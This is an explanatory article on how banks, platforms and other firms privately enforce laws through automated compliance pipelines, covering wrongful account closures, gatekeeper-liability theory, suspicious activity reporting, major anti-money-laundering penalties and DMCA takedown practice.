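# Automated compliance systems and the private enforcement of rules by banks, platforms, cloud providers and AI developers

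## How a company comes to enforce the law, and what an automated system does

In private rule enforcement, a company detects, judges and punishes breaches of the law, or of its own rules, without a court or agency deciding the case. Banks close the accounts of customers they suspect of money laundering, and online platforms delete posts or ban users. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, and AI developers now cut off customers on similar grounds. (Lawyers use "private enforcement" to mean lawsuits that private parties bring under a statute.) In the United States, the modern practice goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to keep records and report certain transactions to the government. Software now does much of the detecting and a growing part of the judging.

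One case illustrates each stage of the process. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his son's infected groin, and his wife sent the pictures to the family's doctor at a nurse's request. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) identifies the father only as Mark. His phone copied the pictures to Google's servers, where an AI tool for spotting new child abuse images flagged them. Under Google's procedure, a human moderator would then have confirmed that they met the legal definition. Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account. He lost access to more than a decade of email, contacts and pictures. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company.

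Mark filled in a review form and explained the infection. Google rejected his request within days and gave no further reason. By then the San Francisco police had begun an investigation, and they obtained warrants for everything in the account. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark appealed again, attaching the police report, and lost. He decided that a lawsuit was probably not worth the $7,000 it might cost. Google stood by its decision, saying that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs and that a search of the account had found an older family video it also considered problematic.

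A father in Houston had almost the same experience in the same week. Neither man recovered his account, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, though one retrieved some of the data that Google had given to the police. A mother in Colorado got her account back after four months, once the newspaper had raised her case with the company. In 2021 Google filed over 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, but these totals do not show how many of the decisions were wrong. BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that tens of thousands of people have complained of wrongful bans by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, though a complaint is not proof of an error.

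### Four degrees of state involvement

No judge took part in closing Mark's account. Federal law required Google to report the images once it had found them, but not to scan for them, and Google itself decided to close the account. The state's involvement can therefore differ from one step of a case to the next, and it has four degrees.

The strongest reason a company enforces the law is that a statute requires it to. American banks must monitor transactions and file suspicious activity reports, confidential reports to the government about a customer, and a firm that does this badly can be fined. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the brokerage Merrill Lynch $7.5 million because a risk-score threshold in its software had kept potentially suspicious activity from reaching human investigators (IBTimes UK, *Merrill Lynch Fined $7.5M After Its System Flagged Suspicious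 Transactions*, 2026).

A state can also induce enforcement without ordering it, either by threatening to hold companies liable for what their customers do or by offering a safe harbour, meaning immunity for companies that meet stated conditions. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were using Yale's network to swap music through Napster, a file-sharing service. Yale blocked Napster immediately, before any court had ruled. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani, 2002) built a theory of over-enforcement on this example.

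Informal encouragement is harder to prove. Banks abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 consumers in the months before June 2026. In *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, Berry (2026) reported that experts believed the banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies, though this is an interpretation of the banks' motives. A customer who suspects that a bank acted on a hint from the government will rarely have a document to show a court.

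In the weakest case, the company acts only on its contract terms. Apple locked the account of Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian software author, in December 2025, shortly after he tried to redeem a faulty $500 gift card. He wrote on hey.paris (2025) that Apple's staff would tell him only that the company had closed the account under its terms and conditions. The card had apparently set off an automated fraud alert, according to heise online's *Apple account blocked*. Apple restored the account on 18 December, after press coverage.

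These degrees matter because they determine whom an injured person can hold responsible. The legal scholar Daphne Keller argues in *Who Do You Sue?* that governments can "launder" their power through platforms, even without intending to, when laws lead companies to remove lawful speech. A user who then sues the platform loses unless the court recognises the state's role in the removal, because the platform has little or no duty to protect speech.

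### Why states use gatekeepers

The standard theory comes from the Harvard law professor Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should punish people who could have prevented a wrong but were not its main authors or beneficiaries. Kraakman uses the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Such parties, like an accountant who can refuse to sign or a bank that can refuse the account, become "de facto cops on the beat".

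Governments find it practical to enforce rules through companies because internet users are often anonymous and scattered across the world, while the company that connects them has an address and money. Hamdani gives this reason for making service providers liable. But according to Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, success against deliberate wrongdoers depends heavily on how easily they can take their business elsewhere. A launderer whom one bank turns away will try another, so a careful gatekeeper achieves little unless its competitors are careful too.

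*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists several reasons gatekeepers may do the job badly: they may put more effort into escaping liability than into stopping wrongdoing, they depend on income from the clients they police, and when several of them work on one transaction they may leave gaps between them. Tuch finds it hardest to establish that punishing the gatekeeper deters wrongdoing more cheaply than punishing only the wrongdoer.

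Hamdani's concern runs the other way, towards too much enforcement. Yale could block Napster at little cost to itself, because the students got the benefit of the music and Yale did not. A provider that bears the full penalty for its users' wrongs, but only a small part of the loss when it blocks something lawful, will block too much. The size of the effect is easy to see with invented figures. Suppose that the owner of a bank account is a launderer with probability *p*. If the bank leaves a launderer's account open, it can expect to pay a fine of $10,000, equal to the harm that the launderer does. If it closes an innocent customer's account, it loses $100 in profit and the customer loses $2,000 in bounced payments and wasted time. The bank does better by closing whenever

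*p* × 10,000 > (1 − *p*) × 100,

which holds once *p* passes about 1%. Put the customer's loss into the sum as well, and the right-hand side becomes (1 − *p*) × 2,100. Closure is then worthwhile only when *p* passes about 17%. Every customer between those two figures loses an account that it would have been better to leave open.

Some economists expected competition to lead customers to pay for more careful providers. Hamdani replies that the bargaining costs too much, and that the gap depends on the business. An auction site takes a percentage of each sale, so it has reason to be careful because it loses money on every lawful listing it removes. A university that gives its students free internet access has much less reason to be careful. Hamdani proposes three remedies: smaller penalties, regulation of the contract between provider and user, or a monitoring standard that the state sets.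 In the example above, a fine of $476 instead of $10,000 would move the bank's threshold to the right level. That works only because the bank loses something when it closes an account. If it lost nothing, any fine would push it to close accounts on the faintest suspicion.

Two current cases illustrate too little enforcement and possibly too much. Merrill Lynch paid $7.5 million for failing to examine alerts. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, says Bank of America closed his account with about $50,000 in it, and that he was still suing to get the money back after 18 months. This is only Horn's side of the dispute, but he was the one who had to start the case.

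The same problem arises in speech law, where intermediaries filter lawful speech because they fear liability for it. Wu's *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* calls this "collateral censorship". Germany's NetzDG law threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove "obviously" unlawful content within 24 hours of a notice. Keller, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, expected over-removal to become more common under such laws and noted that Twitter had already suspended a German satirical magazine.

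Not everyone accepts that liability must have this effect. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that American law shields platforms too broadly. They reason that platforms earn money from the activity of bad actors, many victims are not platform customers, bad actors often cannot pay damages, and automated monitoring has made prevention feasible. This is a good answer to the claim that market pressure is enough, but a weaker one to Hamdani, who saw the main difficulty as telling lawful conduct from unlawful, rather than having the technical power to block it. Software that makes scanning less expensive does not necessarily make that distinction any better. Companies could be liable for wrongful sanctions as well as missed violations, but most systems in use impose liability only for missed violations.

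### Firms as public enforcers

Kraakman's gatekeepers were mostly outside professionals, such as auditors and lawyers. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) argues that American agencies have since used rules, guidance documents and court orders to make the largest companies in the economy act as gatekeepers. Regulators expect Google to police its service providers' privacy practices, BP to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms, and American Express to watch independent debt collectors for deception. These companies must include a right of inspection in their contracts and pressure or punish the businesses that break the rules.

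This reverses the balance of power. When the Federal Trade Commission made Facebook hire an outside auditor in 2012, the auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign off, and Facebook could then have hired someone else. A supplier that loses Facebook as a partner may have nowhere else to go. The large firm's threat is therefore much stronger than the auditor's. This increases the danger Van Loo sees of "an expansive area of unaccountable authority", because courts seldom review such arrangements and the public has no say in the rules. Van Loo does not condemn the model, since large firms sell to the public and already answer to regulators, which may make them easier to supervise than a scattered profession. The article is about businesses that police other businesses, but the worry applies more strongly to individuals, because someone with one bank account or one email address has less bargaining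 power than a supplier.

One reply to these criticisms is that private enforcement is old, and that its being private is a poor guide to whether it does harm. Van Loo concedes that it is old, since the United States relied on businesses to make its personal income tax work. Heydari (2022), in *The Private Role in Public Safety*, makes the argument about harm for the American criminal system, where police have always depended on private people to report crimes and supply evidence. Public bodies also suffer from secrecy, distorted financial incentives and weak accountability, and relying on private ones sometimes reduces these problems. Heydari would judge each arrangement by its results. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but a person whom the police wrongly accuse can demand a hearing before a court convicts them, and Mark had no equivalent at Google. Applying Heydari's test also requires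 knowing how a given system works and where it can go wrong.

### The enforcement pipeline

Automated compliance systems in banking, on platforms, in the cloud and at AI companies all have the same seven steps: rule, detection, alert, review, sanction, report to the state, and appeal. The rule may copy a statute or go well beyond it. Detection applies the rule to everyone. Google's help pages describe two methods of detecting child abuse material. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files, so its mistakes come mostly from errors in the list or from chance resemblance. AI classifiers estimate whether an unlisted image is illegal, and their mistakes come from getting that estimate wrong. Mark's photographs were new, so a classifier had to find them.

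An alert is a case that the system sets aside for examination, usually because a score has passed a threshold. The company chooses the threshold, and the Merrill Lynch fine shows how important that choice is, because investigators don't see cases that fall below it. The alert then goes to review. Google states that people examine all newly identified material before the company acts on it, while banks have begun to give this work to compliance agents, which are AI systems that gather the evidence, judge it and write it up. Human and AI reviewers both see only what is in the file. The law professor Kate Klonick told The New York Times that it is hard to account for things "invisible in a photo", such as the intentions of the person who took it.

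Google's sanctions range from an educational warning to the loss of the whole account. Google reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit that forwards cases to the police. The center received 29.3 million reports in 2021 and had 40 analysts, who concentrated on images that nobody had reported before. The user's first chance to explain is an appeal to Google, after both the sanction and the report. Google now reviews an appeal in such cases at most twice.

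Five questions bring out how one pipeline differs from another. Who wrote the rule? Who decides? Is the person told? Can someone independent review the decision? Who pays for an error? The two cases above give these answers:

| | Google and Mark, 2021 | Apple and Buttfield-Addison, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule? | Congress defined the crime; Google wrote the account policy | Apple, in its contract terms |
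| Who decides? | An AI classifier, then Google's moderators | Apparently an automated fraud alert |
| Is the person told? | Told of "harmful content", with a list of possible reasons | Told that the account was closed, not why |
| Can someone independent review it? | No; the police finding did not bind Google | Not quickly; regulators take months to allocate a case |
| Who pays for an error? | Mark, who never got his account back | The owner, whose devices were partly or wholly useless for days |

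Whether a company must explain its decision depends on the industry and the country. American banks do not have to explain why they closed an account, though they may do so if they don't reveal a suspicious activity report. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that Congress or the regulators should change this. European Union law already requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons.

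### Why rare offences produce many false accusations

Even a company with good software and careful reviewers will sanction many innocent people if the offence is rare. For example, a bank might have 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are launderers. Its detector flags 90% of the launderers and 2% of everyone else. A reviewer then clears 95% of the false alerts and mistakenly clears 10% of the true ones. If the bank sanctions everyone who is still flagged, it sanctions 999 innocent customers and 810 launderers.

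| | Launderers | Innocent customers | Share who are launderers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Sanctioned after review | 810 | 999 | 44.8% |

The last column is precision, the share of flagged or sanctioned cases that are real violations. The general formula for the detector's precision is

precision = *b*·*c* / (*b*·*c* + (1 − *b*)·*f*),

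where *b* is the base rate (the share of customers who are launderers), *c* the share of launderers it catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags. Here *b* is so small that 2% of the innocent outnumber 90% of the guilty by 22 to 1. The bank reaches the right result for 99.9% of its customers, and could truthfully advertise that figure, while more than half of the people it punishes have done nothing wrong. If launderers were ten times as common, the same detector and the same reviewer would sanction 8,100 of them and 990 innocent customers, a precision of 89%. An accuracy figure therefore means little to a customer without the base rate.

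The reviewer provides most of the protection for the innocent. If the reviewer trusts the software too readily and clears only 80% of the false alerts, instead of 95%, the bank sanctions 3,996 innocent customers and precision falls to 17%. Pressure from regulators can do similar damage at the detection step. A bank that fears a fine might lower its threshold, so that the detector catches 95% of launderers and flags 5% of innocent customers. With the original reviewer, the bank would then sanction 45 more launderers and about 1,500 more innocent customers, or about 33 for each extra launderer.

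Real banks cannot fill in this table because nobody has a list of the actual launderers. They cannot know the 90% in practice, and a reviewer's verdict is another judgment that may be wrong. Launderers also change their methods once they learn what the detector looks for.

Review tends to be cursory because it saves the bank little, as the earlier figures for the cost of an error show. A flagged customer in this example has a 4.3% chance of being a launderer. The bank prefers to close an account when that chance is above 1%, but closure makes sense only above 17% once the customer's loss is counted too. If the bank closed all 20,880 flagged accounts without review, it would lose about $2 million in profit from innocent customers. With review it loses about $1 million, mostly in fines for the 90 launderers whom the reviewer clears by mistake. Review therefore saves the bank about $48 a case,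 and the bank has no financial reason to spend more than that on each one. Counting innocent customers' losses, the same review is worth about $1,866 a case.

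## Banks become reporters of suspicion, 1970 to today

The law has required American banks to police their customers since before online platforms existed, but the job began as bookkeeping. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury decide which cash transactions were large enough for banks to report. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never changed it. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

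A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not it suspects wrongdoing. The report identifies the customer and the amount. The Supreme Court upheld these duties in 1974, but some banks neglected them. In 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transactions with foreign banks and paid a $500,000 fine. Customers could also avoid a report by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, and in 1987 the Treasury told banks to add together a customer's cash transactions from the same day.

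Anyone who spread the deposits over a week could still avoid a CTR. To catch that, somebody had to notice the pattern and question its purpose. The Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992 let the Treasury give banks this job by requiring them to report any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible breach of the law.

The 1992 statute also left customers little recourse when a bank reported them. Its safe harbour protects a bank from liability to anyone for making a report or for failing to tell the customer about it. The statute also forbids the bank to tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has reported them. Courts disagree about how far the safe harbour reaches. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), a federal appeals court held that, to be protected, the bank must at least suspect a violation in good faith. Two years later, in *Lee v. Bankers Trust*, another appeals court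 rejected a former employee's defamation claim and held that the statute contains no good-faith requirement. The safe harbour covers only the report, so a bank that closes an account relies on its contract with the customer.

Until April 1996, banks reported suspected crimes on a variety of referral forms, which they sent to several agencies. A single form, the suspicious activity report (SAR), then replaced them, and all reports now go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A bank must file when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and does not fit the customer. The last ground applies only if the bank has looked at the available facts and found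 no reasonable explanation.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and the 1992 protections give banks little reason to apply a higher one. A bank that files a SAR on an innocent customer keeps the customer's business, is unlikely to lose a lawsuit, and never hears a complaint, because the customer does not know about the report. Filing takes only staff time. The over-enforcement that Hamdani expected should therefore be worse for reports than for account closures, because closing an account loses the bank a customer.

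### The model spreads

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required firms well beyond banking to run anti-money-laundering (AML) programmes, brought brokerages into SAR reporting, and made banks verify the identity of new customers and look more closely at accounts they hold for foreign banks. According to GAO, a firm's programme must generally include internal controls, training, independent testing and a named person in charge of compliance.

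The Act also let investigators query the whole industry at once. They submit names through FinCEN, and firms search their records for matching accounts. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN passed on 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and companies to 13,887 institutions, which reported 64,259 matches. Registered firms may also share suspicions with one another, and more than 65,000 SARs mentioned such sharing that year.

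Other countries adopted the same model through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes AML standards. The United States was a founding member in 1989. Under the FATF's recommendations, each country should require financial firms to report suspicion, protect those that report in good faith, and forbid them to tip off the customer. The FATF sends assessors from other countries, publishes ratings and keeps a list of countries under increased monitoring, often called the grey list, but it cannot fine a country. According to the FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for financial transparency, major banks adjust their own risk practices in response to the FATF's findings and so become its unofficial enforcers. Foreign banks may treat customers from a country that does badly as riskier. The Egmont Group, a network of national agencies that, like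 FinCEN, receive financial intelligence, had 182 members in fiscal year 2025, which is one measure of the model's reach.

### From a cash deposit to a report

No statute prescribes the software, but a bank with millions of accounts cannot monitor them manually. Traditionally, the bank writes fixed rules called scenarios. Each scenario describes a pattern that launderers tend to produce, such as money that arrives and leaves within a day, and sets thresholds for the amount, the number of transactions and the period. The software checks transactions against the scenarios and raises an alert for each match.

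Most banks also give each customer a risk score and set stricter thresholds for those with high scores. A simple version might add 20 points for a business that handles a lot of cash, 15 for frequent transfers abroad and 10 for an account less than six months old, and treat anyone with 30 or more as high-risk. A convenience store with a new account would score 30, and a salaried nurse who has banked there for ten years would score nothing.

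Suppose a bank's scenario for structuring counts the cash deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 that a customer makes on different days within two weeks. Two such deposits trigger an alert for a high-risk customer, three for a medium-risk customer and four for a low-risk one. The three customers below are all medium-risk.

| Customer | Cash deposits in two weeks | Total | Alert? | What happens next |
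|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | $9,500, $9,200, $9,800 | $28,500 | Yes | Analyst passes it on; investigator recommends a SAR |
| Restaurant | $8,400, $9,100, $8,700 | $26,200 | Yes | Analyst closes it |
| Launderer who knows the rule | Five deposits of $7,900 | $39,500 | No | Nothing, unless another scenario catches it |

None of these deposits leads to a CTR, because no customer deposits more than $10,000 in a single day. If the office worker had deposited $9,500 in the morning and $9,200 in the afternoon, the bank would have had to report the $18,700 total.

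A first-level analyst compares each alert with what the bank knows about the customer. The restaurant told the bank when it opened the account that it expected to deposit about $60,000 in cash a month, so the analyst records the reason and closes the alert. The office worker earns $4,000 a month and has no business, so the analyst opens a case. A second-level investigator then reviews older activity and linked accounts, and finds that each deposit was sent the next day to a company the customer had never mentioned. The investigator writes a narrative, and a compliance officer or committee decides whether to file. The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

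The bank in this scenario chose its $8,000 floor. At $7,500 it would flag the launderer in the table, but also many shops. Banks test such choices by sampling activity just below a threshold and asking investigators whether any of it looks suspicious. But from the sample the bank learns only what its own investigators would have suspected, not who was laundering money.

A genuine match can also have an innocent explanation. Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and kept her deposits below $10,000 because her mother had told her that larger ones made extra paperwork for the bank. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized about $33,000 from her account on suspicion of structuring, without charging her with a crime. The government dropped the case the next year. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves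 require a SAR. The bank must have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a CTR. This guidance is sensible, but the bank still has to guess at a motive from a list of deposits, and the gag makes it awkward to ask the customer.

Reviewers discard most alerts. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. This ratio is some evidence of how useful the alerts were, but much weaker evidence of how useful the SARs were, because filing a SAR means only that the bank found no reasonable explanation for the activity.

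### HSBC, TD Bank and the price of missing something

The large AML penalties have mostly punished banks for money that their systems never examined. In December 2012, HSBC's American bank entered a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends criminal charges as long as the company meets certain conditions. The bank accepted responsibility for rating Mexico in its lowest category of money-laundering risk. Because of that rating, it failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers and $9.4 billion in banknotes from its Mexican sister bank in the second half of the 2000s. Drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion, roughly five weeks of its 2012 pre-tax profit.

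The agreement also describes what HSBC did once it knew that prosecutors were interested. It went from 92 full-time AML employees in January 2010 to about 880 by May 2012, and in 2011 it spent about nine times as much on AML work as in 2009. It ended its relationships with 109 foreign banks because of risk. Prosecutors counted these steps in HSBC's favour, but they do not show how many of the 109 banks had done anything wrong.

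TD Bank's failure was simpler and larger. In October 2024 it became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, and its group agreed to pay about $3 billion in total. According to the Justice Department, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The monitoring excluded all domestic automated transfers, the type used for payroll and bills, and most cheques. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022.

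The reason was cost. Executives enforced what staff called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not to grow from year to year even as the bank's profits and risks did. The bank spent less on its American AML programme in 2021 than in 2018, while alerts piled up. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them bribed employees with gift cards worth more than $57,000. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also barred TD's American retail banks from growing beyond the $434 billion in assets they then held. That limit may well hurt TD more than the fine, because the bank had planned to expand in the United States.

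According to the economics in the first section, the threat of an enormous penalty for missing launderers should have made TD Bank too eager to report. Instead, the bank underspent on monitoring, probably because penalties are rare and late. FinCEN issued three civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, to TD Bank, a casino and the American arm of the security company Brink's, while about 335,000 institutions and other filers sent it reports. A manager who cuts the monitoring budget saves money this year, and the fine, if it ever comes, arrives when someone else is in charge.

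Firms do not always fix their compliance programmes after being ordered to. UBS Financial Services, the brokerage arm of the Swiss bank UBS, agreed in 2018 to repair its AML programme, and in August 2026 it paid $125 million because it had not done so, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*. Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, reports that the failure left more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires, worth over $10 billion, unmonitored.

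The Bank of America case concerned how the bank handled its software's alerts as well as what the software missed. In a 2024 order, the OCC faulted the thresholds the bank used to decide which alerts became cases. In October 2026 the bank admitted wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. It had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026). FinCEN credited an OCC fine toward $750 million of its $1.2 billion penalty, as reported in MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*, so adding the two would count that money twice. The bank must also hire an outside firm to search its old transactions and report what the bank missed.

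Banks can see from these cases that regulators punish missing reports and hardly ever punish needless ones. The economist Előd Takáts modeled the consequence in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In the model, a bank that fears a high enough fine reports everything, including transactions it does not suspect, and the government can no longer tell which reports matter. Takáts therefore suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. The model explains defensive filing well, but the effect is harder to see in the totals. SARs rose by only about 2% in fiscal year 2025, which began nine days before TD Bank's plea. One year is a short test, though, and most of the increase could come later, as banks finish rewriting their rules. In 2026 the regulators moved partway toward Takáts's position by proposing to concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's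 *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

### Who uses 4.8 million reports?

FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), up from 4.3 million three years earlier. It also received 21.5 million CTRs. Ten filers sent about 45% of the SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's review of that year.

Banks complain that they hear nothing back. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the banks that kept track said law enforcement had followed up on a median of 4% of their SARs. The institute wants a lighter burden for its members, and the figure probably understates how often SARs are used, because an investigator can read one without contacting the bank.

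In response, investigators cite their own figures on how they use the reports. Agents of IRS Criminal Investigation, the branch that investigates tax and financial crime, searched Bank Secrecy Act data in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025, according to the IRS (2026). In nearly 80% of the investigations, the main subject appeared in a suspicious activity report. Between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, 98% of prosecutions that used the data ended in a conviction. The FBI linked reports to 47.6% of active investigations in its organised-crime drug programme and 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

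Both sides can be right, because investigators report the share of their cases that involve a SAR, while banks want to know what share of all SARs are connected to a case. FinCEN's data allow a rough estimate of the second figure for the FBI. In fiscal year 2025, subjects of the five FBI programmes it lists appeared in about 20,100 SARs, or 0.4% of the year's total. This count leaves out other federal agencies, the police and any reports that investigators may find useful in later years, so the true share is higher, but it would have to be roughly 25 times higher to reach a tenth of all SARs.

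The strongest figure on the investigators' side is that 11.7% of IRS Criminal Investigation's new cases began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, about nine in ten of them with a SAR. These cases might never have existed without a bank's suspicion. In most of the others, agents already had a suspect and looked the person up, which is still useful because a report can lead them to an account they did not know about. But the 80% figure does not show how much an investigator can learn from a SAR, because it is not compared with the share of similar people who have done nothing wrong and also appear in one.

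GAO found that agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to look at about 5.4% of the CTRs filed between 2014 and 2023. CTRs require no suspicion, and SARs presumably get more attention. GAO recommended ways to cut the number of unused reports, such as raising the threshold, and calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have removed at least 90% of CTRs each year. The IRS objects that small amounts matter. The median cash transaction in the CTRs that its investigators used was a little over $12,000, and nearly half of the investigations they opened had a main subject with a CTR under $20,000. Both agencies' findings may be accurate, but they do not settle whether to raise the threshold, because nobody knows which of those cases would have failed without the CTR.

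The missing evidence is mostly about outcomes. Nine federal agencies can copy the data into their own systems, and FinCEN does not track what they do with it. In 2022 GAO found that agencies rarely recorded what a report had led to, and it urged the Justice Department to produce better statistics. FinCEN's survey of its users found that 91% considered the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that response rates below 80% may limit the survey's usefulness. The IRS launched a programme in March 2025 to give banks more feedback, and teams in 94 judicial districts meet regularly to pick out reports worth pursuing. Without a record of outcomes, though, a bank cannot learn which of its suspicions were right. The office worker's case looks the same in its files as a mistaken one, so the bank's next set of scenarios will repeat any errors in the last one.

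### The FATF's verdict in December 2026

The newest outside assessment is the FATF's evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026 after a visit in March. It is favourable to banking supervision but severe about almost everyone else who handles money for clients. It rated the American system highly or substantially effective on nine of eleven goals and described it as "mature and highly capable", according to Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*. The strengths included financial intelligence and the supervision of the core financial sector.

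The two lowest-rated goals concern gatekeepers outside banking and the ownership of companies. Lawyers, accountants, firms that set up companies and trusts, and estate agents still have no comprehensive AML duties. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) had rated their supervision moderately effective. Kraakman's point about gatekeepers applies here, since a launderer turned away by a bank can buy a house through a lawyer instead.

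Congress required most companies to tell FinCEN who really owned them, and reporting began in January 2024. That year FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's rating on the relevant rule from non-compliant to largely compliant. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The regime now covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, down from 32 million companies under the original plan, and the FATF has cut the rating to partially compliant, as Pycraft reports. FinCEN cites privacy and data security, and it plans to delete the information it holds on American owners. The FATF wants the exemption for American owners removed. It has put the United States under enhanced follow-up and given it three years to carry out its main recommendations.

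The exemption leaves more of the work of identifying owners to banks. State registries generally do not collect the names of a company's real owners, so banks have to rely largely on what an American shell company tells them about its ownership.

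## Platforms automate copyright and child-abuse enforcement, 1998 to 2016

Congress turned banks into enforcers by ordering them to report and fining them when they failed, but with online platforms it relied mostly on immunity. Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*), enacted in 1996, protects a platform in two ways. Courts may not treat the platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, so the victim of a libellous post can generally sue only the person who wrote it. The platform also owes no damages for restricting, in good faith, anything it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even where the Constitution protects the speech. The company can therefore leave an offensive post up or take it down, and its users and advertisers influence that choice more than any court does.

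Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so platforms still face liability over child-abuse images and pirated films and music. Platforms automated enforcement early in both areas, and for copyright they did so mostly because of the threat of damages.

### The takedown bargain

Under the U.S. Code, a court can award a copyright owner between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A site that hosts millions of users' files could not survive many such awards. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 therefore offered sites a safe harbour.

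Suppose a photographer finds her picture on a stranger's blog. She sends the blog's host a notice identifying the picture and the copy. To keep its immunity, the host must promptly remove the copy and tell the blogger. If the blogger thinks this was a mistake, he can send a counter-notice, and the host must then restore the picture after 10 to 14 business days unless the photographer tells it that she has sued. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that hosts don't have to respond to notices, but those that ignore them give up their immunity. To keep it, hosts must also close the accounts of "repeat infringers", a term the law leaves vague.

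The terms favour the sender, although a court decides any case in which both sides persist. She swears under penalty of perjury only that she is authorised to act for the copyright owner. The blogger must swear that he believes the removal was a mistake, give his name and address, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. His page stays down while he waits. In October 2008, a few weeks before the presidential election, YouTube took down several of John McCain's campaign commercials after copyright complaints.

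The company has good reason to remove whatever it is asked to remove. Suppose a video earns its host $5, and leaving up an infringing copy would cost it the $750 minimum. The host then does better to remove the video once the chance of infringement passes about 0.7%, by the same reasoning as for the bank in the first section. Beyond the lost $5, removing a lawful video costs the host almost nothing, because its terms of service usually rule out a claim by the user.

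For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen service providers and senders of notices, and found companies behaving much as this calculation would predict. Most providers received few notices and had people read them, but most also removed material even when they doubted the claim, and four complied with every request. One described refusing a notice as "betting the company". Only one respondent saw more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Some users feared a lawsuit, and one provider described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed complaints to get an ex-wife's address from her counter-notice. Copyright owners complained that pirates in Russia and Ukraine filed bogus counter-notices, knowing that nobody would sue them there.

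The same researchers also drew a random sample of 1,826 from the 108 million removal requests that reached Lumen, a public archive of such notices, between May and October 2013. They and a group of law students compared each request with the material it targeted, where that was still online. In about one case in 25, the material plainly did not match the copyrighted work. One request over a song by the singer Usher targeted a film called "House of Usher". In all, 28.4% of requests raised some question about their validity. About one in 14 involved possible fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching.

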